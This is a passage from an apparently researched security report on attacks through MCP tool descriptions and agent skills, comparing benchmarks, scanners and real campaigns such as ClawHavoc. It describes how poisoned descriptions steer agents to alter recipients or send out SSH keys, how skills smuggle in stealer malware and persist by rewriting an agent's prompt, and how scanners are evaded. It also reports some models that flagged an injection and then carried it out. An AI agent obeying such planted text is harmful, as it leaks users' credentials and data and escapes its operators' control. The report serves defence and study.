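Broad permissions widen the gap further. *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a test in which OX connected Anthropic's Claude Code, running the older model Haiku 3.5, to a malicious server. The server first requested a harmless file, and the tester chose "always allow". It then requested a sensitive file of a kind that often holds passwords, and received it without another prompt. Anthropic replied that this is the documented behaviour and that a model's ability to spot malicious content is not a security boundary. A newer model might refuse the second request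 more often, but on Anthropic's view users should not rely on that.

Asking for approval after every change is an unreliable remedy, because legitimate servers change often and people who see many prompts stop reading them. Between the first and latest versions of the servers in *MCPEvol-Bench*, developers modified or withdrew 54.6 per cent of the original tools. Kraishan found that, among 8,900 registry servers with more than one version, 40.6 per cent had kept the same identifiers while a description or destination changed.

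The changes are unevenly spread, however. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the same registry for 89 days and found that about 12 per cent of entries changed within a month. Three-quarters of the servers with enough observations never changed, and the busiest 5 per cent accounted for 61 per cent of all changes. If tool definitions change about as often as registry entries do, most users would therefore see few prompts. Neither Kraishan nor Bharti could check whether they do, because the registry does not record tool definitions.

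Clients could also limit prompts to the most worrying changes. Kraishan counted 370 servers, 4.2 per cent of those with several versions, that kept their name but moved their remote address to a different host. Most of these moves were probably routine, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. Kraishan recommends asking for consent again whenever the host changes, and having the client record the host and a hash of the package on first use. These checks work only if the client enforces them correctly. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* describes a flaw in Claude Code, Codex, Copilot and Gemini that let an attacker replace a trusted plugin with a malicious one even though the agent had pinned the trusted plugin's hash.

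### How many servers are malicious?

OX's largest study, *Plug and Pray*, covers 542,207 components from npm, PyPI, MCP servers and agent skills, which OX analysed between July and October 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OX could identify the source's owner for 70 per cent of MCP servers, compared with 93 per cent of npm packages. It also found that 67 per cent ran on infrastructure the publisher controlled, where outsiders could not verify the code, and that 82 per cent were malicious in the first version OX saw.

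These percentages cannot all be shares of the same group. The 82 per cent must be a share of the servers OX judged malicious, because otherwise hardly any MCP server would be safe to install. The base for the other two is less clear. The magazine explicitly applies only two further figures to "flagged" servers, of which 22 per cent contained prompt injection or tool poisoning and 16 per cent ran code during installation or import. The 67 per cent may also describe flagged servers, because only 35.9 per cent of version records in Kraishan's census listed a remote address. OX may instead have drawn on other marketplaces with more remote servers. The article does not give the number of malicious servers, so readers cannot use it to work out how common they are.

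An identifiable owner offers limited reassurance. The developer behind `postmark-mcp` used his real name, and the malicious Postman releases came from the company's own account.

Defences that compare versions look for suspicious differences between a new release and an earlier, trusted one. If a server was malicious from the start, they have no clean version to compare with, and a client that records a hash on first use would preserve the malicious version. OX found that 82 per cent of the malicious servers were malicious in the first version it observed, so comparing versions could expose at most 18 per cent of them. But some of the 82 per cent may have turned malicious before OX began watching them. The figure also gives a squatted package with a handful of victims the same weight as a hijacked server with thousands of users. Comparing versions could have caught both Postman and `postmark-mcp`,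 and it is most useful for established servers, where a malicious update reaches the most people.

No independent study has produced a comparable count of malicious servers. *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Li and Gao, 2025) surveyed 67,057 entries in six registries and, according to Kraishan, identified 833 vulnerable servers, but vulnerable servers are not necessarily malicious. Kraishan's own scan comes closer because it also looked for hidden instructions in tool descriptions. It found none in 14,353 servers, and Kraishan calculated that at most 0.027 per cent of servers could contain obvious hidden instructions.

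That limit is probably too low. The scanner extracted tool descriptions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories, so it could not check them in the rest. Applying the same formula to 4,238 raises the limit to about 0.09 per cent. More importantly, Kraishan looked for hidden instructions and common coding weaknesses, not malware, and read the code on GitHub rather than the packages that users install. The line that made `postmark-mcp` malicious was in the npm package, so this scan would have missed it.

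## Hidden instructions in tool descriptions

Tool poisoning is prompt injection placed in a tool's description or other metadata. The surveys by Kraishan and OX did not establish how common it is. Researchers know more about what happens after an agent loads a poisoned description, because they can test that in a laboratory.

### How a poisoned description takes effect

Suppose the example company adds a second MCP server, a remote one that looks up public holidays, so that its agent can tell customers when the office is closed. When the agent starts, the client sends `tools/list` to both servers. The holiday server returns a single tool, whose description contains an ordinary sentence about dates, followed by an instruction to change the recipient of outgoing mail. The framework copies the whole description into the prompt beside the email server's descriptions. When a customer later writes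 to ask about a refund, the model drafts a reply and follows the instruction, changing the recipient in the arguments for the email server's sending tool. The email server sends the message as requested. The holiday tool never runs, and the log shows one normal call to a trusted tool.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) designed all the test attacks in *MCPTox* to work through a legitimate tool in this way. They argue that an attacker would do so because calls to a familiar tool attract less suspicion, and because permission rules that would restrict an unknown tool often already allow the familiar one. Of the three kinds of attack they tried, the one in the holiday example worked best, succeeding 46.7 per cent of the time on average. In this kind of attack, the model makes the call the user wanted but with an altered argument.

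They also found that wording matters a good deal. An effective description states when the model should act, what it should do and why this is supposedly necessary. The researchers moved malicious instructions into tool descriptions from InjecAgent, an older benchmark that plants them in tool results. Against the small model Qwen3-8b, these succeeded 0.1 per cent of the time, compared with 41.8 per cent for the purpose-written descriptions. The older instructions said what to do but not when, so the model mostly ignored them. Adding the emphatic commands used in early prompt injections raised success by less than three percentage points.

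A poisoned description makes the model propose the altered call, so an approval prompt that displays every argument would expose the change to a user who reads it. `postmark-mcp`, by contrast, added its hidden recipient after the user's approval.

### Three ways into the prompt

Shaikh and Montaruli distinguish three fields through which a server's text enters the model's context. The tool description influences the model while it decides which tool to use, the descriptions inside the input schema influence it while it fills in arguments, and the tool's response influences what it does after the call. Descriptions and schemas arrive with the tool list, before the user has asked for anything. A response arrives only if the model calls the tool, but it lets the server add instructions even if the tool list looked harmless.

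Users rarely see this text, because a client can show them only a tool's name while passing the whole description to the model. Attackers can also hide words from people who open the description. *MCP-38* lists zero-width characters and look-alike letters among the methods. Such tricks may be unnecessary and can fail. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, payloads in invisible characters never succeeded in 209 runs, while plain sentences often did.

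*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) compares seven clients and gives an example of how little an approval prompt may reveal. In the code editor Cursor, the model read a configuration file and a file from the folder that normally holds SSH keys, then passed their contents to the server through a hidden parameter, while the user saw only a request to add numbers. Claude Desktop refused to read the files. Gemini CLI and Claude Code offered partial protection, and a watchful Gemini CLI user might have noticed something odd.

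### Twelve frameworks and eighteen models

In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli of the software company Dynatrace tested whether the framework between the server and the model offers any defence. They ran every combination of 12 frameworks, 18 models and 45 attack scenarios, 9,720 in all. They counted OpenAI's bare programming interface as one of the 12 frameworks, to serve as a baseline.

In each run, the agent connected to a legitimate server, which offered five tools for handling files and making web requests, and a malicious server, which supplied the poisoned text for that scenario. A shared folder held a planted secret. The researchers gave the agent a harmless task and checked separately for intent and execution. The intent check searched the agent's tool calls for the secret or for the address of a server that the researchers ran to catch stolen data. The execution check looked for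 an incoming request in that server's log. An attack counted as successful if either check was positive, but a call that the model wrote and the framework never carried out did not count.

Attacks succeeded in 2,113 (22.9 per cent) of the 9,215 runs that produced a verdict. Runs without a verdict ended in errors or paired a model with a framework that did not support it. In 64.9 per cent of the successful attacks, the evidence was a tool call that the framework carried out, and nothing reached the researchers' server. Another 23.0 per cent reached the server without the secret. The remaining 255 runs, 12.1 per cent of the successes and 2.8 per cent of all runs with a verdict, delivered the secret to the server.

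That last figure probably understates what a real attacker would get. In 1,067 of the successful runs, the model put the collecting address into a call to one of the malicious server's own tools. These dummy tools recorded the call and returned a preset answer without sending anything on. Working tools could have transmitted whatever the model gave them.

The overall rate is otherwise well measured. A second complete run differed by 0.1 percentage points and gave the same verdict for 93.5 per cent of the combinations, and the researchers checked 1,259 transcripts by hand. But the rate is an average over a particular set of attacks, some far stronger than others. For example, descriptions that switched into Chinese or German and presented the theft as a compliance step succeeded in 66 per cent of runs.

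### Why Pydantic AI and AG2 scored low

The choice of framework made little difference on average. Nine of the twelve, including the bare OpenAI interface, had attack success rates between 23.4 and 26.1 per cent. Shaikh and Montaruli read the frameworks' code and found none that inspected the content of a description, limited its length or compared it with an earlier version. The choice could still matter for an individual model, as Llama 4 Maverick's rate varied by 36.5 percentage points across the same nine.

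Pydantic AI, at 16.6 per cent, did better because it refuses to register two tools with the same name. In 14 scenarios the malicious server reused the name of a legitimate tool, so registration failed and the model never received the malicious text. The researchers counted the 250 affected runs as resisted attacks. Without them, Pydantic AI's rate would be 25 per cent, about the same as the others had over all 45 scenarios. An attacker can get around this by choosing an unused name.

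AG2's result of 4.6 per cent comes from the way it executes tools. Its executor seldom completed the outgoing request in a poisoned description, and no stolen data reached the researchers' server in any AG2 run. Of its 37 failures, 24 were reads of a planted file. But the models running under AG2 still wrote the malicious calls, and Shaikh and Montaruli warn against treating it as hardened, because those calls would run if the tools were connected differently.

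smolagents had the highest rate, 34.4 per cent. It has the model write Python code and presents each tool as a Python object, with the description as its documentation. Shaikh and Montaruli suggest that models trained to be wary of ordinary tool definitions may be less so when the same text appears as code documentation. They did not test that explanation.

### Intended calls and executed calls

In MCPTox, Wang and colleagues inserted poisoned tools into the prompt alongside 353 real tools from 45 live MCP servers and recorded which call the model produced. The average attack success rate over 20 model settings was 36.5 per cent, and the highest was 72.8 per cent, for OpenAI's o1-mini. They did not measure the effects of the calls, so an attack would count as a success even if the requested file did not exist or a framework blocked the request.

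Many AG2 runs would count as successful attacks by the standard used in MCPTox, because the model generated the harmful call. Shaikh and Montaruli do not count them, because the calls were never executed. Intended calls measure how easily a text can steer a model, which is what someone choosing a model needs to know. Estimating damage requires counting executed calls, since these measure what happens to a whole system, including any accidental obstacles in its framework.

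MCPTox is also stricter in that it counts an attack as failed if the model calls the poisoned tool itself, because Wang and colleagues do not consider such a call stealthy. These calls made up 18.9 per cent of the failures they analysed. Many of Shaikh and Montaruli's successes were calls to the malicious server's own tools, and MCPTox might have counted a good share of them as failures.

The change of measure does not explain why the later study found lower rates, because Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When the Manual Lies*, counted an attack as successful only if it left evidence in a sandbox, such as a new file or a server log entry, and still found higher rates than MCPTox. They ran 32 test cases five times on each of eight models, most of them released in 2025. Success rates ranged from 72.3 per cent for Qwen3 32B to 99.7 per cent for GPT-4o. The models also finished the user's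 own task in more than nine in ten cases, so the user would have had little reason to suspect anything. Attacks succeeded more often when the poisoned description was attached to an existing, familiar tool (95.2 per cent) than to a new one (82.8 per cent).

*COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026) held the agent program fixed and changed only the model. The nine models failed in 44.3 to 81.6 per cent of trials, but a model cannot see some of the 25 types of attack, such as redirecting its network connection. Two types rely directly on poisoned descriptions. One gets the model to make unnecessary preliminary calls and succeeded in 51.9 per cent of trials, and the other alters the user's parameters and succeeded in 43.0 per cent. *COPEX* also scored six attacks in two ways. Automatic checks of the logs gave 76.7 per cent, and a language model acting as judge gave 83.3 per cent.

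| Study | What counts as a successful attack | Range across models | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | The model requests a harmful call through a legitimate tool | 5.1–72.8% | 70.9% |
| Liu and colleagues | The harmful effect appears in a sandbox | 72.3–99.7% | 90.0% |
| Birhan and colleagues | Log check or model judge, depending on the attack | 44.3–81.6% | Not tested |
| Shaikh and Montaruli | The framework carries out a suspicious call, or a request reaches the researchers' server | 0.4–49.7% | 3.6% |

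DeepSeek-R1 ranks near the top for attack success in one study and near the bottom in another. The studies used different attack wording and agent programs, and perhaps different versions of the model. The gap may also arise because Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure how often each model completed its task without poisoning, so a model that struggles to make a working tool call will look resistant in their table. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen3 32B sometimes escaped an attack because it could not follow the steps. The low rates for DeepSeek-R1 and for Gemma 3 27B, at 4.1 per cent, may therefore be weak evidence of their safety.

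### Description scanners

A framework or client could scan descriptions for suspicious text before showing them to the model. Shaikh and Montaruli tested this with a simple scanner that looked for phrases typical of instructions, for encoded text and for descriptions longer than 500 characters. It rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios. The phrase check alone caught all 20, and the other two checks added only false alarms.

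The scanner missed 25 scenarios. In some, the instructions were outside the description, for instance in a tool's response. In others, they were phrased as a policy, written in another language or used invisible characters. An attacker who knows the scanner's patterns can easily reword a description until it passes, so a detection rate measured on attacks that weren't designed to evade the scanner is optimistic.

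It also flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, or 7.2 per cent. Six of the nine mentioned another tool on the same server for a legitimate reason, such as telling the model to use a newer version. The descriptions came from ten servers, so the scanner averaged nearly one false alarm per server. Poisoned servers are presumably much rarer than safe ones, and users who saw an alarm on most installations would learn to ignore it.

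An off-the-shelf scanner did worse on a different set of cases. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested Cisco's MCP scanner offline, with its ten bundled sets of pattern rules. The scanner detected 15.9 per cent of tampered cases and raised false alarms on 16.3 per cent of clean ones, so its warnings barely helped distinguish the two. The test was hard because some of the tampering changed only a server's code, and the scanner reads only the tool list.

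Language models can also do the scanning, and they should cope better with paraphrase. Birhan and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 check the user's task, each tool definition and each response. This cut the average attack success rate across eight attacks and four models from 80.6 to 41.2 per cent, but nearly all of the improvement came from attacks that don't use poisoned descriptions. Scanning should have mattered most for the two attacks that do use them, yet they succeeded in 26 of 40 runs without it and 26 of 40 with it, though this is a small sample.

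Liu and colleagues tried filters based on Meta's LlamaGuard, a model trained to recognise harmful content. The attack's success rate fell from 99.7 to 84.4 per cent against GPT-4o but rose from 98.0 to 99.8 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. They conclude that a filter can be counterproductive, but the rise amounts to about three of 160 runs and could easily be chance. They explain the weak effect more convincingly by saying that the filter looks for open malice, while a poisoned description presents the harmful step as something the tool needs in order to work.

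### Better models

Benchmarks of older models suggested that tool poisoning would get worse as models improved. In MCPTox, turning on Qwen3-8b's reasoning mode raised the attack success rate from 14.0 to 41.8 per cent, and Wang and colleagues concluded that better instruction-following made models easier to exploit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in fewer than 3 per cent of cases.

Newer models from Anthropic have reversed that trend. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, Claude Fable 5 failed in 2 of 465 scored runs (0.4 per cent), Claude Opus 4.8 in 1.5 per cent and Claude Sonnet 5 in 1.9 per cent. The older Haiku 4.5 failed in 12.5 per cent and Sonnet 4.5 in 14.5 per cent. Opus 4.8 also explicitly refused 223 times, citing the poisoned description, so its low failure rate does not come from an inability to use tools.

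Tests of prompt injection in general show a similar improvement. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's results on a benchmark that gives the attacker up to 15 attempts per case. Attacks succeeded in 2.0 per cent of cases against Claude Opus 5, 5.5 per cent against Opus 4.8 and 20.0 per cent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In September 2026 Anthropic called Claude Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on a similar benchmark. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios, but also cites OpenAI's admission that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

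These results are progress, and for an operator who can choose the model, they matter more than any choice of framework. They don't yet justify loading descriptions from untrusted servers. The 45 scenarios in Shaikh and Montaruli's study were the same for every model and came from published techniques, so models may have seen similar attacks in training. A real attacker can write new ones and keep trying. On the benchmark that Schneier quotes, the success rate against Opus 5 was 0.2 per cent for one attempt and 2 per cent within 15. An attacker who poisons a description gets another attempt in every session of every user who has installed the server, and the operator of a remote server can reword the description whenever it fails.

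Results also depend on the attacker's goal. Claude Opus 4.7 never altered a user's parameters in the COPEX trials, but it made the unnecessary preliminary calls in 40 per cent of them. Such a call may be harmless in itself, but it means the agent followed a stranger's instructions.

Many agents run on weaker models. Amazon Nova Pro failed in 49.7 per cent of Shaikh and Montaruli's runs, Llama 4 Maverick in 44.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 in 44.0. Newer or larger models were not always safer, and Mistral Large 3 failed twice as often as Mistral Large 2. The example company reaches its model through litellm, which makes it easy to change providers. If it switched from Claude Sonnet 5 to Nova Pro to save money, the average failure rate in this test would rise from 1.9 to 49.7 per cent with no other change to the agent.

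Models sometimes also recognise an attack and carry it out anyway. In 4 of its 10 failures, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote that the description looked like a prompt injection and then made the malicious call. If the agent is running unattended, nobody may read that warning until later. Liu and colleagues observed that some DeepSeek and Claude models carried out the harmful step, then noticed that the result did not fit the user's request and repaired it, for example by restoring a deleted file. This kind of repair is not possible when the model has already sent out a password.

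### Who accepts responsibility

Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations before they published, and all five were rejected. One report was about descriptions that change after approval. The maintainers of the MCP development kit replied that protection lies in the host application's review of tool calls. LangChain received two reports. It replied to one that its library should pass on the server's information exactly as given and was "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". The other was about a function that silently skipped checks of tool inputs against their schema, which LangChain said was intended behaviour when it closed the report.

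Microsoft argued that the attacker must already control the MCP server, and that the documentation for its AutoGen framework describes such servers as trusted. (AutoGen is separate from AG2, the community fork used in the tests.) deepset, the company behind the Haystack framework, took much the same view and expects users to vet outside servers as they would any other service. Only deepset promised a change, a clearer explanation in its documentation.

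Shaikh and Montaruli call this an accountability vacuum, in which each layer shifts responsibility to the next. No model provider contractually guarantees resistance to injection, not even Anthropic, whose models did best. The development kit's answer depends on users seeing what they approve, which the Cursor test contradicts.

The study understates the strength of Microsoft's objection for local servers. Someone who controls a program on the user's machine can often read the agent's files and tokens directly, so they have little need to persuade a model to send them. The researchers ran all their servers locally, although remote servers can send the same text over HTTP. The objection is much weaker for a remote server, or for a local one confined to a sandbox. The operator of such a server may be able to reach the user's files only through the tool list and responses, which a framework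 that trusts the server passes to a model that can open those files.

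## Malicious agent skills

A skill consists of instructions, and people install it because they want the agent to follow them. A malicious step can therefore sit among legitimate steps written in the same form. In a tool's description, which is supposed to state what the tool does, an instruction to the model looks out of place to anyone who reads it.

### How an agent finds and follows a skill

Most users get skills from public registries. ClawHub is the registry for OpenClaw, and the cloud company Vercel runs another, skills.sh. A third, SkillsMP, indexes over four million skill files (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026, *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*). Early in 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish on ClawHub.

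An agent may also choose a skill itself. In March 2026 the security company Silverfort found that anyone could raise a skill's download count on ClawHub without logging in, and used this to push its own test skill to the top of the ranking. According to Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026), the inflated count misled agents as well as people, because OpenClaw's agents preferred the most downloaded skills when choosing for themselves.

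When a request matches an installed skill's description, the agent loads the full instructions and carries them out with its own permissions. Yang and colleagues describe a skill for summarising spreadsheets whose last step, presented as validation, has the agent upload the file to an outside server. The example company's agent has a shell, a folder of customer orders and an open internet connection, so one extra step in its refund skill could send those orders to an attacker. This needs no malicious program, so a later search of the container for malware would find only a text file.

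"The agent already has the permissions it needs," OX's research lead told Infosecurity Magazine. OX found injected instructions in 26 per cent of the skills it flagged in its study. None of the flagged skills ran code at installation because the format has no build step in which code could run, though the agent may run a skill's scripts later.

*Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* (Qu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which agents carried out harmful steps placed in skill documentation 11.6 to 33.5 per cent of the time. Openly worded malicious commands never worked against the best-defended combination of model and agent program.

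### Scripts, downloads and bare instructions

A skill with scripts can attack much as a poisoned package does. Koi's *clawhavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026) describes two skills for searching the prediction market Polymarket, both with code that appeared to work. About 180 lines in, the search function also fetched a command from the attacker's server and ran it, which gave the attacker a live shell on the user's machine. A reviewer who checked only the setup steps would have missed it. A cruder weather skill, `rankaj`, read the file where OpenClaw stored its keys for paid AI services and posted the contents to a web address.

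Other skills contain no malware themselves but instruct the user to install it. Under a heading such as "Prerequisites", they list a helper program that the skill supposedly needs. Windows users get a link to a password-protected archive, which antivirus software cannot scan. Mac users get a terminal command that installs Atomic Stealer, a program that criminals rent on Telegram to steal passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets.

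Researchers disagree about whom this text deceives. The Chinese antivirus company Antiy, in *ClawHavoc* (2026), sees it as a trick on the human reader, who is used to installing awkward dependencies. In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) describe the agent itself following it. Probably both happen, since an agent with a shell can perform the step and an agent without one can pass it on to its user.

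Skills can also make money for their publishers through the agent's ordinary actions. Unit 42 (2026), Palo Alto Networks' security research team, found one called `money-radar` that compared banks and brokerages for users in China and Singapore. Its instructions required the agent to fetch a product list from the publisher's server before answering any question, and to recommend the affiliate links on that list. The publisher could change the recommendations without changing the skill. Another skill, `letssendit`, had agents pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet before the launch of a new token, which the operator could buy first at the lowest price. A virus scanner has little to detect in either case, because the agent makes normal web requests and payments.

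Fake prerequisites are by far the most common method among known cases. Guo and colleagues collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, and 607 of them (86.3 per cent) used fake prerequisites. Only 12 (1.7 per cent) tried to take over the agent itself, for instance by rewriting its goals. However, two accounts uploaded 81 per cent of the skills, so these proportions mostly reflect what a couple of attackers preferred.

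They also seem to conflict with *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, in which Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), of the security company Snyk, found prompt injection in 91 per cent of confirmed malicious skills. The gap probably comes from different definitions. In a sample scan that Snyk (2026) published with its announcement, the scanner labels a fake prerequisite as prompt injection because it is a deceptive instruction outside the skill's stated purpose. Guo and colleagues class the same trick as malware delivery.

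### The ClawHub campaign

ClawHub opened in January 2026, and Antiy dates the first malicious skill there, a trading bot, to the 27th. OpenSourceMalware's *clawdbot skills ganked your crypto* counted 28 malicious skills up to 29 January and a second wave of 386 from 31 January to 2 February. Koi then audited all 2,857 skills in the registry, judged 341 (12 per cent) malicious, and traced 335 of those to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

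The attackers chose names that people would search for. Koi counted 111 skills for cryptocurrency users, 57 for YouTube, and 29 that imitated the name of ClawHub's own command-line program. Antiy found documentation of 500 or 700 lines, which made the skills look professional and helped hide the malicious step.

By 5 February, Antiy had found 1,184 malicious packages in ClawHub's history. Twelve accounts had uploaded them all, and two of those uploaded 1,067. Koi's count had more than doubled to 824 by 16 February, but its share of the registry fell from 12 to under 8 per cent because the registry had grown to more than 10,700 skills. Antiy's figure is probably higher because it includes packages that ClawHub had already removed, and it may count several versions of the same skill.

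ClawHub first let users report skills and hid any skill that three people had reported. It then added automated screening, which included pattern rules, a language model's assessment and a check by VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus engines.

Unit 42 still found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May. One account published two of them on 17 May, using the old prerequisite trick with a new server and new malware. ClawHub's audit passed one and gave no verdict on the other. Another skill had malicious text at the start of a file, followed by 22 megabytes of padding, so scanners that skip very large files never read it.

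Tencent reported a skill that passed ClawHub's checks while containing a script that could fetch and run any code its author chose. The script disguised this as recovering saved data. The script's server no longer responded, so Tencent simulated the attack. The file's name, `poc.py`, suggests it may have been a proof of concept.

The 12 per cent that Koi found at the height of the campaign is a poor guide to how common malicious skills are in general. Yang and colleagues cite a survey of 98,380 public skills, which reported 157 (0.16 per cent) as confirmed malicious. When they reviewed the 157, they judged only 95 to be malicious, 34 harmless, and the other 28 either risky without ill intent or impossible to decide. The survey may also have missed some malicious skills, so the true rate could be higher or lower than 0.16 per cent.

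### Snyk's 1,467 flawed skills

Snyk published its scan of 3,984 skills from ClawHub and skills.sh on 5 February, in the middle of the campaign. It found at least one critical issue in 534 skills (13.4 per cent), and its reviewers confirmed 76 as malicious. The scan found security issues of any severity in 1,467 skills (36.8 per cent), a figure that some secondary reports wrongly give as the number of malicious skills.

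The mistake probably comes from Snyk's own announcement. Its headline includes "1467 Malicious Payloads" and prompt injection in 36 per cent of skills, but its table shows that the prompt-injection detector flagged 2.6 per cent of ClawHub's skills. The announcement also puts skills with hardcoded passwords or keys at 10.9 per cent, against 0.7 per cent in the technical report by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues. The 10.9 per cent figure matches the rate for suspicious downloads in the same table, so someone may have copied it into the wrong row.

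A flaw rate measures how many skills an attacker could exploit, and most flawed skills have honest authors. The most common finding on ClawHub, at 17.7 per cent, was that skills read outside content such as web pages or social media posts. An attacker could plant instructions in that content, but reading it is often the skill's purpose. Such a weakness can still be serious. The skill for the website Moltbook told agents to download its instructions again whenever a new version appeared, so the site's operator could have redirected the agents of 1.5 million users. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues did not accuse the operator of planning this.

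Even the 534 skills with critical issues include an unknown number of harmless ones, because an unusual download link was enough to trigger a critical finding. The count of 76 is a minimum, because the reviewers did not have time to check every flagged skill. Koi's count of 341 in the same week lies between the two.

Snyk reported that its critical detectors caught 90 to 100 per cent of the confirmed malicious skills and raised no false alarms on the 100 most used skills on skills.sh. Both tests were easy. Reviewers had found the malicious skills by examining what its scanner flagged, so any skill the scanner missed entirely would not have been in the test set. The 100 popular skills were unlikely to resemble malware.

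### Clean copies that turned malicious

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a campaign on the skills.sh registry. Zenity, which sells security for agents, disclosed the campaign in August 2026. On 2 July an attacker copied the source code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, into a GitHub organisation with a nearly identical name. Skills from the copy appeared on skills.sh by 5 July, unchanged from the originals. On 11 July the attacker added a malicious setup guide in seven places, and the skills reached eighth place on the registry's trending list the same day.

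The skills' main files still described legitimate tasks and sent the agent to the setup guide only when it needed to install or start Paperclip. Some skills did so through another skill. This staged loading kept the harmful instruction out of the file that a cautious user would read first. The guide presented the attacker's copy as the only supported version and told the agent to download and run a program without verifying the server's identity. The program searched more than 100 locations for cloud credentials, SSH keys, registry tokens and the configuration of AI coding tools.

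The same attacker published two malicious packages on PyPI in July, and researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour. The malicious skills stayed on skills.sh for 22 days because nobody noticed them sooner. Vercel and GitHub removed them on 2 August, within 12 hours of Zenity's report. People and automated scanners were looking for malicious packages on PyPI, but the harmful part of the skills was a line in an installation guide.

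By then the registry showed more than 1.7 million installs for the family, which is a poor measure of the number of victims. Several skills showed nearly 300,000 installs each, and anyone who installed the whole family would have been counted once for every skill. Some people installed the skills in the six days before the setup guide turned malicious, and many others may never have asked their agent to install Paperclip. Zenity does not know how many machines the malware reached.

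Removing a skill from a registry does not delete installed copies. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports Zenity's warning that users had to remove those copies by hand. The skill's text may also survive in other repositories that copied it.

Deleting a malicious skill's folder may not be enough to remove it. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* mentions a skill, found by Zenity, that told the agent to rewrite its own system prompt so that it would reinstall the skill if it was deleted. Guo and colleagues found a skill in the ClawHub collection that added a command to Claude Code's settings, so that every later session fetched and ran the attacker's code, even if the user never used the skill again.

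### Skill scanners

Some scanners match a skill's files against fixed rules, and others have a language model read them. Yang and colleagues tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills, most of which researchers had constructed for testing. They ran the model-based scanners with three models, so some results below are ranges.

| Scanner | Method | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills blocked |
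|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own rules | Rules | 7.4% | 0% |
| skillscan-security | Rules | 85.1% | 50.4% |
| Cisco's skill-scanner | Rules | 36.1% | 12.0% |
| Cisco's skill-scanner | Rules and model | 88.1–95.1% | 16.6–17.8% |
| NVIDIA's skillspector | Rules | 52.0% | 17.3% |
| NVIDIA's skillspector | Rules and model | 68.7–94.2% | 7.0–22.2% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | Model | 79.8–87.5% | 7.3–13.6% |
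| skill-vetter | Model | 92.4–94.6% | 6.3–30.8% |

Detection rules work best on explicit code and known files. They had trouble with skills whose harmful instructions were written in ordinary language. On one set made up mostly of such attacks, Cisco's rules caught 7.5 per cent, and adding a model raised this to 96.8 per cent.

VirusTotal caught 87.9 per cent of the 703 real malicious skills that Guo and colleagues collected, but only 21.6 per cent of their full benchmark, which also included 3,214 generated attacks of many kinds. It recognised the ClawHavoc files, which antivirus companies already knew. Recognising known files helps against repeat uploads, but this reliance on known files also explains why a new server and new malware could defeat VirusTotal in May. It flagged only 4 of 4,000 popular harmless skills, so its alarms deserve attention.

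Model-based scanners miss attacks for other reasons. In most of their misses, they identified the malicious step but did not block the skill. In more than half of its misses, skill-vetter dismissed harmful instructions because the folder contained no code to carry them out, even though carrying out instructions is the agent's job. Cisco's scanner sometimes did not pass the instructions to its model because they exceeded the input limit, the same weakness that the padded ClawHub skill exploited.

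False alarms mostly come from judging an action without its purpose. Access to credentials or local files caused 36 per cent of the findings that Yang and colleagues reviewed. One scanner blocked a phone-call skill for sending its API key to the service that issued it, which is a normal way to log in. Adding instructions for skill-vetter to weigh an action against the skill's purpose cut its false alarms with GPT-5.4 from about 66 to 9 of 150 harmless skills in one test set.

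The rates also vary between studies. Cisco's scanner, used with a model, flagged about 17 per cent of harmless skills in Yang and colleagues' study and 37 per cent in Guo and colleagues'. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) paired the scanner with a small model, and it flagged 40 of 60. Results can also vary between scans of the same skill. Over three runs, AI-Infra-Guard gave different verdicts on 64.3 per cent of the real-world skills in one set, so an attacker whose skill fails could submit it again.

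Malicious skills are rare, so even a good scanner's alarms are unreliable. The best result in the table came from skill-vetter with the model Qwen3.6, which caught 93.0 per cent of malicious skills and blocked 6.3 per cent of harmless ones. If 100 of 10,000 skills were malicious, it would catch 93 and block about 624 harmless ones, so roughly seven of every eight alarms would be false. Scan results for existing registries are noisier. NVIDIA's scanner recommends against installing 45.8 per cent of the ClawHub skills that Yang and colleagues checked. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reports that ClawHub's three scanners gave conflicting results on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills they all covered.

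Scanning skills is cheap enough that cost is a weak reason not to do it. At the prices Yang and colleagues used, checking a skill with skill-vetter and Qwen3.6 costs about a tenth of a cent, so scanning the 85,130 ClawHub skills they collected would cost around $100. Paying people to review the alarms costs far more. Skill-vetter also still misses new styles of attack. On a benchmark that Yang and colleagues had not used during development, their improved version missed about 114 of 154 malicious skills with Qwen3.6 and about 32 with GPT-5.4.

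## Poisoned container images and build tools

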